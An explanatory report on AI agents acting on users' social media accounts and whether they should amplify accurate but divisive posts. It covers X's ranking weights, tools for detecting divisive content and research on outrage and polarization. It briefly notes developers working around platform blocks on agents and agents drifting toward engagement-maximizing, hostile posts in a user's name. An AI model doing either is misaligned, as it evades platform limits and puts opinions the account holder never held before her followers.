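# Should AI agents acting on users' social accounts amplify divisive but true content?

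## What does an AI agent do when it runs someone's social media account?

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as posting or sharing, as well as draft text. On social media, an agent can use a real person's account with that person's permission. It reads the feed, chooses posts to react to, and likes, replies, reposts or writes under the account holder's name. The account holder is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. A covert influence campaign differs because the people behind its accounts hide who they are.

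An agent running someone's social media account can amplify existing content, which means increasing the number of people who see it, by sharing, quoting, replying to or liking it. Much of the content it could amplify is accurate but also divisive, meaning likely to raise hostility between social or political groups. People who run their own accounts decide whether to share such posts. When an agent runs the account, someone or something else has to make that decision, which raises the question of whether agents should amplify this content.

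People already hand parts of this work to agents. In *FridAI*, a podcast episode for business owners, Hamilton (2026) describes two set-ups. A co-host's agent watches his feeds and messages, flags posts that are quickly gaining attention, and finds his own popular posts that are worth quoting again. Hamilton's agent checks every hour for comments that deserve a reply, drafts one, and learns from his edits. Companies also sell similar agents ready-made. Bolta's *AI Social Media Manager* starts at $19 a month, and its agents draft, schedule and publish posts with the customer's approval.

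Others run a general-purpose agent on their own machine. The best known is OpenClaw, which *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes as a self-hosted assistant that remembers past sessions, sends emails and controls a web browser. By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred its code on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A star is a bookmark, so the figure measures interest better than use. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these agents post on social media.

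### One cycle of a delegated account

For example, a nurse with 4,000 followers might tell her agent to "keep my account active and help it grow". The agent finds two accurate and enraging reports. Item A says that a hospital concealed avoidable deaths. Item B says that a court convicted an asylum hostel resident of assault. The nurse has never mentioned either story to the agent.

The agent first reads recent posts from her feed, replies to her, and perhaps search results on nursing. If it reads the recommended feed, the platform's ranking system has already selected most of what it sees.

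Next, a language model selects posts by comparing them with the instruction. Items A and B look promising because people are reacting to them. The agent then decides whether to like Item A, repost it unchanged, quote it with a comment, reply to it, write a new post about it, or leave it alone. These options differ in how much the agent says in her name, since a quote presents an opinion as hers while a like adds no words.

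The agent sends a structured request to the platform's interface, with the post's identifier and any accompanying text. X opened an official connection for agents on 30 June 2026, according to mcp.directory's *X (Twitter) MCP Server* (2026). The user logs in once through a browser, and from then on the agent acts with that account's permissions. The functions X lists include search, trends, bookmarks and long-form Articles, but not ordinary posts. Some third-party connectors, such as Glama's *x-mcp*, let an agent post, quote, like and repost when the user asks in plain language. An agent can also skip the interface and work in a browser where the user is already logged in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as fast and hard for websites to tell from a human visitor.

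Last, the agent sees the likes, replies and new followers that result. If it records what did well, it starts the next cycle from that record. Bolta sells an agent for this step that uses past results to come up with the next post.

### Degrees of delegation

How much the agent decides depends on what the nurse has asked of it.

| Degree of delegation | What the nurse does | What the agent settles |
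| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting for approval | Reads each draft and publishes it herself | Which items she sees, and the wording she starts from |
| Explicit order | Says "repost this report on the hospital" | Little beyond the timing |
| Standing instruction | Says once "keep my account active and help it grow" | Which items to use, what to do with them, and whether Items A and B fall under the order at all |
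| Inferred preferences | Gives no order on the matter | All of the above, and also what she would want |

A standing instruction is a general order that the user gives once and the agent applies to later cases. It saves the user the most effort with the fewest words, but it also leaves the most unspecified.

The boundaries in the table are blurrier in practice. Hamilton can now answer a comment in less than a minute. He still approves every reply, but the agent chooses which comments reach him, and a person who approves drafts that quickly may not weigh each one. The nurse's instruction doesn't mention hospitals or asylum seekers, so to apply it well, an agent already has to infer what she would want from her old posts, likes and edits.

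*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives a more innocent example, in which a user asks the agent to summarise the day's messages and decide which to answer first. The user has let the agent judge whose message matters most, probably without noticing. The paper warns that users come to delegate more through convenience and habit, and recommends keeping delegation visible and easy to reverse. Rodrigue's guide for the software vendor Hootsuite, *What is a social media AI agent?* (2026), similarly advises users to decide in advance which tasks the agent does alone, which need approval and which people do themselves. Most people who type a one-line instruction will not have made those decisions.

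### How ranking turns one share into wider reach

If the agent reposts Item A, the platform's ranking affects which of the 4,000 people see it. Large platforms order their feeds by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, like or share, a method called engagement-based ranking. X is the easiest case to describe because it publishes much of its code.

Each time someone opens the "For You" feed, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts that person follows and some from strangers. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, a model then estimates the probability of about sixty different actions by this viewer on this post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

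score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the main weights in X's algorithm as of August. Copying a post's link had a weight of about 20. A reply, a quote or a share by direct message had about 5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Some weights were negative, such as −234 for reporting a post.

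Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a follower of the nurse has a 10% chance of liking a photo of the ward's new garden, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of quoting it. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.005 = 0.08. If the follower has a 4% chance of liking Item A, a 3% chance of replying, a 1% chance of quoting it and a 0.5% chance of copying its link, Item A scores 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.32. That is four times the photo's score, although the follower is less likely to "like" Item A. A 0.1% chance that the follower reports Item A would subtract 0.234, leaving the two posts roughly level. The formula therefore favours posts that make people reply and pass things on, rather than anger as such, as long as few people are likely to report them.

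The weights apply to predictions about a particular viewer. The formula contains no running count of reactions, so a reply does not add five points to a post, though the weights are commonly misread that way. An agent's actions spread a post in other ways. A repost makes Item A a candidate for the feeds of the nurse's followers, although X multiplies the score of reposts and replies by 0.75. Followers who quote it or reply pass it on to their own followers. Their actions also enter their recent history, which X uses to find more posts for them.

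Early reactions may also help the original post spread. According to Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, one user's reading of the code as it stood in early December 2026, a post's first like and its 32nd like each give strangers another way to come across it. On the same reading, X recommends only original posts to strangers, so the nurse's repost would stay among her followers, while the newspaper's own post about the hospital could spread much further.

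An agent can also amplify a post by disagreeing with it. If the agent quotes Item B to object that one man's crime is not evidence about other refugees, everyone who reads the objection also sees Item B. A reply has much the same effect, because X drops a reply from the feed if it cannot load the post above it. The published formula has one term for replies, which covers furious replies as well as friendly ones.

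There is evidence that this affects what people see. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values. The researchers scored the posts in each user's "Following" feed, which shows accounts the user chose, and algorithmic "For You" feed against those values. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in "For You" than posts that matched them. The researchers think this happens because people often respond to what offends them, and the platform treats the response as a sign that they want more. An agent that replies angrily on the nurse's behalf would send the same signal, even if she wasn't angry.

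X's ranking weights change over time. Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708 in December and notes that X now labels posts that fish for replies, and may stop counting predicted replies in those posts' favour. In October Elon Musk said that X was building models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), which called the effect on feeds uncertain. An agent running a delegated account does not need to know the exact weights if it learns from its results, because it will drift towards whatever the ranking currently rewards.

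### What users feared and wanted

Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, explored whether people would want an agent to act for them on social media. They define a clone as an AI delegate built from a person's own data that acts on social media as that person would. They held 38 interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about a workbook of eight imagined uses. Fourteen participants considered owning a clone. The other 18, who were friends of six of those owners, considered interacting with one and spent five minutes chatting with a simple clone of their friend. The six owners then came back to read the chat logs.

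One of the eight concepts, "Clone Housekeeping", is close to the nurse's instruction, in which the clone keeps its owner active by liking and commenting on friends' posts. Ten of the fourteen owners welcomed having a clone keep up old contacts or look for new ones, and one said he wanted to support his friends without scrolling all day. But six of the eighteen friends said they would be displeased to find a clone doing this, because the attention had taken its owner no effort.

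Owners worried most about authenticity. They disliked the idea of a clone posting on trending topics they knew little about, because the post would put an opinion they had never formed on their record. They also expected clones to misjudge the audience, for instance by addressing a new colleague like a childhood friend, so many wanted to supervise them. Some participants thought they would start imitating their clones to seem consistent, which would be uncomfortable if the clone had been angrier than its owner.

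People nearly always wanted to know when they were dealing with a clone, but they were less keen to disclose it when the clone was their own. Every owner expected to take responsibility and put things right with the other person if their clone misbehaved. Owners typically split the blame between themselves and the developers, and assigned none to the clone.

The volunteers, all under 35, were describing what they expected from products that mostly did not exist, and none of the eight concepts dealt with divisive news. Liu and colleagues conclude that a clone should work out for itself how to do a task, but should only strengthen sentiments its owner already has, not create new ones. Sharing Item A might pass that test if the nurse has posted about patient safety for years, but if she has never written about asylum, sharing Item B would give her a public position she did not take.

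### Who could decide

Four parties could decide what happens to Items A and B. The nurse could narrow her instruction or ask to approve anything contentious. The AI developer shapes the model, including how the agent interprets "help it grow" when the user gives no further instructions. The platform controls which acts an agent may perform and, through ranking, how widely each one spreads. The state can pass laws that bind the other three.

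Platforms and developers disagree about who should have the final say. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which platforms block agents and developers look for ways around the blocks. They report that X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style access. They think people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. That would protect the nurse's right to delegate, but it would not tell the agent what to do with the two reports. She has given no view on either, so unless the platform or the law forbids the act, the choice depends on the inclinations the agent acquired in the developer's training.

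## When is a true post divisive, and can software tell?

An agent can follow a rule about divisive posts only if it can recognise them. A post is divisive if it is likely to raise hostility between groups, which it can do without angry wording. The effect depends on the audience, so a court report may be divisive on a local politics page but unremarkable in a newsletter for criminal lawyers.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

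People call a post divisive because it expresses outrage, because it attacks an out-group (a group that the author and intended readers don't belong to), because readers disagree about it, or because it misleads even though every statement in it is true. A post can have any one of these properties without the others.

Outrage has the most careful definition. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) count a person as expressing moral outrage if they are reacting to what they see as a violation of their morals, feel something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blame someone or want them punished. A passenger fuming at an airline fits this definition without setting any social group against another. An attack on an out-group, however, can be calm. Neighbours can disagree about a bypass and stay friends. A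 misleading headline about a medicine can misinform people without making them dislike anyone.

| Property | Item A, the hospital | Item B, the hostel resident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expresses outrage | The report may be dry, but people who share it will often add blame | A court report usually expresses none |
| Attacks an out-group | No, its target is the hospital's management | Not in its words, though mentioning the hostel invites readers to blame the other residents |
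| Readers disagree about it | Little, since few people defend hiding deaths | Readers may accept the verdict and still disagree about whether the hostel is relevant |
| Misleads although true | Possibly, if it leaves out when the deaths happened or how other hospitals compare | Hardly on its own, but easily as one of many such reports |

Item A is enraging but not very divisive, unless a political party makes the hospital a campaign issue. Item B is duller but more likely to turn one group against another. An agent that judged by tone would wrongly rate Item A as the more divisive of the two.

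### How accurate crime reports can create a false belief

Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, of whom 2,000 live in asylum hostels. In one year the courts convict 5 in every 1,000 people of assault, both inside and outside the hostels. That makes 10 hostel residents and 490 others. Hostel cases get more replies, so the nurse's agent shares 8 of the 10 hostel cases and only 12 of the other 490.

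Her followers see 20 accurate reports. If they treat these as a fair sample, they will estimate the hostel residents' rate of assault, relative to everyone else's, as

(8 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (12 ÷ 98,000) ≈ 33.

They would believe that hostel residents commit assault 33 times as often as their neighbours, when the two rates are actually the same. If residents had committed assault twice as often, the agent could have shared the same 20 reports. Checking each report would turn up no error, because the error comes from which reports were selected. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025), which studies how news circulates on Twitter, notes that subtler forms of misinformation may not include any article that is misinforming on its own.

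A single headline can have the same effect if it leaves out how large the groups are. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2022 *Washington Post* headline that correctly said most people dying of covid were now vaccinated. Most Americans were vaccinated by then. If 80% of a population is vaccinated and unvaccinated people die at three times the rate, there will still be 80 deaths among the vaccinated for every 60 among the unvaccinated. The newspaper later changed the headline.

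### Evidence on true but misleading stories

The most detailed evidence comes from the first three months of the covid vaccine rollout in the United States. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some of them known misinformation, changed people's intention to get vaccinated. The only feature that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. The researchers then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of users who had seen the link.

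According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), vaccine-related links on Facebook received 2.7 billion views, of which 0.3% went to stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Flagged stories reduced vaccination intentions more per view, but so many more people saw the unflagged sceptical stories that their total effect was 46 times as large. The most-viewed link, a mainstream report about a doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media never click through.

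Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) estimates the total effect at a drop of about 2.3 percentage points in vaccination intentions, or very roughly 3 million people who might otherwise have been vaccinated. This figure needs caution because the experiments measured only intentions, and the researchers had to assume that a headline affects someone scrolling through Facebook much as it affects a survey participant. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) points out this extrapolation and instead models how exposure to antivaccine tweets relates to vaccinations county by county. The 46-to-1 comparison is probably more reliable than the 3 million figure, because overestimating every headline's effect by the same proportion would not change the ratio.

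Political stories can mislead in the same way, although vaccine scepticism differs from hostility between groups. Allen told Penn Engineering that the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was about military ballots, mostly for Donald Trump, that had been found in the trash. The story was real, but its headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

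To study what people do with such stories, Goel and colleagues followed a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users from May 2018 to November 2021. They identified mainstream articles that the same people tended to share alongside articles from fake news sites, adjusting for each article's popularity. They then compared the top 1% of articles on this measure with articles from the same outlets that fell outside the top 5%. Software reduced every text to simple storylines of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people", and the researchers counted how many of these also occurred repeatedly in fake news or in claims that fact-checkers had rejected.

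The articles that circulated with fake news averaged 0.94 such storylines, against 0.58 for the comparison articles. The gap held in 17 of the 18 versions of the test. After the researchers adjusted for the politics of each article's audience, the odds of containing such a storyline were still about 1.24 times as high. The University of Maryland, where Goel did the research, lists exaggerated crime, the risk with Item B, among the recurring themes.

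This is weaker evidence of harm than the vaccine study. It shows that certain accurate articles appeal to people who also share fake news, but it doesn't measure what their followers came to believe. The storylines are also crude. For example, the researchers count the storyline that Russians hacked the Democratic National Committee as potentially misleading, even though it is true.

Later work has tried to get software to detect what a story omits. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) used news previews, the picture and headline people see before they click, to test openly available models that process images and text. The models often failed to compare the preview with the full article, and so missed omissions that changed the meaning. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) proposes a more explicit method. The software finds other reports from the same time, pairs each sentence of the article with them, and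 prompts a language model to state the fact the article lacks. This could help an agent with Item A, if another newspaper had reported when the deaths happened. It would help less with a series of reports like Item B, since each report could be complete while the series as a whole was still lopsided.

### Training a classifier on outrage

One way to measure divisiveness is to have people label posts and train software to reproduce the labels. Brady and colleagues built their Digital Outrage Classifier from 26,000 tweets about five American controversies, including Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court and a United Airlines crew's treatment of a passenger. Five liberals and five conservatives rated each of the 16,000 Kavanaugh tweets for outrage, and trained experts labelled the rest.

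The classifier correctly labeled 75% of tweets it had not trained on. About 44% of the tweets contained outrage, so always answering "no outrage" would have been right 56% of the time. The classifier's F1 score was 0.71. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the outraged posts and is usually right when it flags one. Its labels matched those of a general negative-sentiment classifier in only 29% of cases, so it does more than detect negative sentiment.

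But the classifier detects only outrage in the text, one of the four properties. It would probably flag a demand to jail the hospital's managers but not the court report in Item B. A story about an asylum hostel is also very different from its training data, and Brady and colleagues warn that it may work less well on other platforms and topics and should be tested before it is used on new material.

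### Scoring posts for partisan animosity

Language models can apply a written codebook directly, without thousands of labelled examples. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from a scale that political scientists use to measure people's antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, and adapted it to posts. It has eight parts:

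- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters
- scepticism towards facts that favour the other side

Each part gets a rating from 1 to 3 for how much the post would promote that attitude in its audience, so totals run from 8 to 24. The model's prompt for each part contains the attitude's name and definition, a list of factors to look for, and an instruction to give a rating with a reason.

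The researchers tested GPT-4 on 200 political Facebook posts that two of them had already rated by hand. GPT-4's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals, where 1 would mean both put the posts in the same order, and differed from them by 1.2 points on average. The individual parts of the score varied much more.

| Part of the scale | Accuracy | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
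| Support for partisan violence | 90% | 0.87 |
| Dislike of the other party's supporters | 91% | 0.71 |
| Scepticism towards the other side's facts | 56% | 0.52 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 98% | 0.50 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 73% | 0.30 |

The human raters gave 99% of the posts the lowest rating for undemocratic candidates, so a program that always answered "1" would have beaten GPT-4's 98%. Jia and colleagues argue that these rare attitudes hardly affect the totals. That is a fair argument for ranking a feed, but it is less reassuring for an agent deciding about one post.

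GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably agree with the human raters more often, but that would not fix the flaws in the codebook. On the question about support for undemocratic practices, a post gets a 2 if it contains partisan name-calling, emotion or exaggeration, even if it supports nothing undemocratic. An emotional post about Item A could therefore score above the minimum, even though the question has nothing to do with hospitals. The printed instructions also give no rating for a post that calmly says the losers should reject an election result.

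*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler version in an experiment that reordered people's X feeds. A language model gave each political post one point for each of eight attitudes it expressed, and the researchers counted a post as polarising if it scored at least 4. By this measure, 33.1% of the political posts that participants saw were polarising, or 10.6% of all posts in their feeds. The participants were Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 election, so other people's feeds may well contain fewer polarising posts.

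Both versions deal with hostility between American parties. Item B mentions no party, so it would probably score close to the minimum even if it turned many readers against refugees. Covering it would require rewriting the parts of the scale for other groups and testing them again.

### Separating approval from viewpoint

Bridging means favouring content that wins approval from people who usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that add context to a post and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model under the programme's earlier name. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 is helpful and 0 is unhelpful:

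predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean, reflecting how readily people rate notes helpful in general. The user intercept i_u is high for a lenient rater. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single axis, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note intercept i_n is the approval left over after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, and is the note's score. The model estimates the axis from which users tend to rate the same notes alike, without labels for who is on the left or right.

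Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater is equally lenient (i_u = 0), and raters have a factor of −1 if they lean left and +1 if they lean right. Three volunteers write notes on Item B.

| Note | Left raters who found it helpful | Right raters who found it helpful | Share of all raters | f_n | i_n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This paper always smears refugees" | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.20 |
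| "Conviction rates in the town are the same inside and outside the hostels" | 13 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 80% | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| "Refugees deserve better than this" | 10 of 10 | none rated it | 100% | −0.58 | 0.12 |

For the note about smears, the formula gives a left-leaning rater 0.3 + 0 + 0.20 + (−1 × −0.50) = 1, and a right-leaning rater 0.3 + 0 + 0.20 + (1 × −0.50) = 0, which matches how they voted. In 2022 a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, so only the note about conviction rates would pass. A simple vote could not separate these two notes, because both have 80% support.

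The perfect record of the note that only left-leaning raters saw could mean that the note is excellent or that it is partisan, and the formula can fit the ratings either way. To settle such cases, the model penalizes large values when it fits the ratings, and it penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoint factors. It therefore attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, and the note stays hidden until people on the other side rate it too.

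Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and found that Democrats rated the notes this kind of model picked about 3 percentage points more helpful than those picked by simpler methods, while Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. But the parties still differed, with nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans finding the selected notes helpful. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) say in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that X has kept the basic design, and they criticise it for giving all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

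The same calculation could measure how much a post splits opinion, since a factor far from zero means that the two sides rate it differently. But people can disagree without hostility, and the model can't score a post until enough people from both sides have rated it. An agent choosing whether to share a new post would usually be deciding before then.

### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 posts in the nurse's feed are divisive, and a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It catches 45 of the 50 divisive posts but also flags 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

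This happens because harmless posts are much more common than divisive ones. If the divisive share were 10.6%, the figure Piccardi and colleagues found for whole feeds, 52% of the flags would be correct. At 33.1%, their figure for political posts, 82% would be. These figures include their own model's mistakes, so they are only a rough guide. An agent could therefore do better by checking only political posts, although the detector would probably make more mistakes there, because a heated argument about taxes is easier to mistake for hostility than a photo of a garden. A weaker detector that correctly classified 75% of divisive posts and 75% of harmless ones would produce about 275 flags in a feed with 5% divisive posts, and only one in seven would be correct. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent does with a flagged post under its sharing policy, since asking the nurse does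 less harm than silently dropping the post.

An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose a tenth of the harmless posts come from people whose dialect the detector tends to misclassify as anger. It could wrongly flag 55% of those posts and 5% of the rest, and its overall rate of false flags would still be 10%. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that communities and even individuals express outrage in their own ways, which a classifier trained on consensus labels may miss.

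The people who supply the labels can introduce errors too. Brady and colleagues found that politically mixed groups of five raters were about as consistent as groups who shared the same politics, but raters can be consistent and still be harsher on one political side. Jia and colleagues got their labels from two members of their own team. The two agreed closely, but any mistake they both made would have counted as the correct answer when the team tested GPT-4.

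Equal treatment of viewpoints is hard to define. Goel and colleagues found that right-leaning articles were more likely to contain storylines that also occur in misinformation. An agent that held back articles with these storylines would interfere more often with conservative users, including when the article was accurate.

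## What does divisive content do to the people who see it?

How many false flags an agent should tolerate depends partly on how much harm divisive posts do. Suppose the nurse's agent reposts Item B. The repost can worsen relations between groups only if people pass it on, the ranking algorithm shows it to more people, seeing it changes what they think of refugees, and that change affects how they act. Researchers have studied all four steps, mostly with posts about American party politics. The evidence is plentiful for the first two, mixed for the third and thin for the last.

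### Do hostile posts spread further?

In 2017 William Brady and colleagues reported that tweets spread further if they contain words that are both moral and emotional, an effect they called moral contagion. They counted words from a fixed list in about 313,000 tweets on same-sex marriage, gun control and climate change. Each additional word from the list was associated with roughly 20% more retweets. The list covers more than outrage, since it includes "compassion" as well as "kill" and "protest".

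Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, got the same result from the original data, then applied the method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects from covid to Brexit. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two, those about covid and the Mueller investigation. When the researchers adjusted for features such as the author's number of followers, the effect remained for the Mueller tweets but not for the covid tweets.

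They also tested a deliberately absurd rival explanation, which they called XYZ contagion, by counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Higher counts predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. Taken alone, the letters predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did in five of the six. These letters don't make people retweet a post. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, which may partly explain the result, but the broader problem is that many things correlate with sharing in a dataset this large.

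Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a replication on 849,266 messages, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. They found a 15% increase in sharing per word. They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found a 12% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. Burton and colleagues had worried that researchers could choose whichever analysis worked, and fixing it in advance prevents that. Their other worry remains, because the result is still a correlation even across millions of messages. The 12% probably describes how widely shared messages differ from the rest fairly well, but an agent may not gain the same amount by adding an angry word.

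The effect also varies by subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* finds that on Chinese social media, moral-emotional language spreads widely when people see an issue as one of individual behaviour, but the effect weakens or can even reverse when the issue is how institutions govern. Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than verified accounts and institutions did. If these findings hold elsewhere, an indignant comment might help the nurse's repost of Item B more than her repost of Item A.

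Mentions of political opponents predict sharing much more strongly. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that refer to the opposing side, such as "leftist" or the names of its politicians, and found that each one went with 67% more shares. The increases multiply:

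predicted shares = shares without such words × 1.67^(number of out-group words)

A post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get 167 with one word about the opposing side and 279 with two. The increase per word was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Words about the author's own side made no reliable difference. Each word about the opposing side was also associated with about twice as many "angry" reactions.

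These figures are correlations too, and they count mentions of opponents, not hostility towards them. One of the most popular Facebook posts from the liberal outlets, with 82,886 shares, just announced that President Trump had been impeached. That was true, and people had good reasons to share it other than dislike of Republicans, so some of the 67% may reflect how important the news was. Item B names no party, so the figure doesn't apply to it directly, although refugees can also be an out-group for some readers.

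Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, came closer to measuring hostility itself. They used a language model to label 62,118 posts from partisan American Facebook accounts in July 2024. In an ordinary week, hostile posts from either party got a little under 50% more engagement than other posts. But after a gunman shot Donald Trump, Republican posts expressing solidarity got 53% more engagement than other Republican posts, while hostile ones got only 20% more. After Joe Biden withdrew from the race, Democratic posts expressing solidarity got 91% more engagement, compared with 79% more for hostile ones. An agent that learns from its results would therefore usually find that hostile posts increase engagement, but sometimes that friendlier posts increase it more.

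### Does ranking put more hostility in front of people?

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking system. To find out what the ranking adds, researchers have to compare differently ranked feeds for the same person at the same moment. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, before the platform became X.

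Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they rated the tweet's author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards a political out-group and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

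The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological feed vary.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards an out-group | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | not asked | −0.17 |
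| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the figure would be 77%. The ranked feed had a much smaller effect on how readers felt about their opponents. All the differences in the table were statistically significant, and GPT-4's ratings of the tweets gave similar results.

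Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. An agent that judges success by replies would learn what people react to rather than what they want to see.

Ranking posts by what people say they want also has a drawback, because it can leave in attacks on their opponents. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before, and readers' feelings about the two groups did not differ significantly from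 those under Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. An agent that only asked the nurse which political posts she enjoys could likewise protect her from insults while still passing on insults aimed at other people.

The audit covered two weeks on a platform that has since changed its ranking, and twenty tweets are a small pool to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data, matching left-leaning and right-leaning participants to correct for the imbalance, and looked at which accounts gained visibility. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility, as did accounts that Elon Musk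 replied to or retweeted. Accounts that posted more about politics tended to lose visibility after controlling for these other factors. This suggests that Twitter rewarded agitation rather than political content as such, which matters for the nurse's instruction to help her account grow.

### Does exposure change how people feel about each other?

The best evidence that hostile posts change attitudes comes from the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. The outcome of most interest was affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing political group. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party.

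Two experiments used a browser extension to alter people's X feeds. In each, everyone's feed was left unchanged for three days, then the extension altered some people's feeds for seven days while a control group's stayed the same. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile political posts far down the feed, and the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day that matched the viewer's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Short questionnaires sometimes appeared among the posts, and participants took a longer survey the day after the experiment ended.

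| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the other party, next day | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, while using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the two next-day results come very close to zero, so either result would be weak evidence on its own, but all the estimates are in the expected direction, which strengthens the case. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

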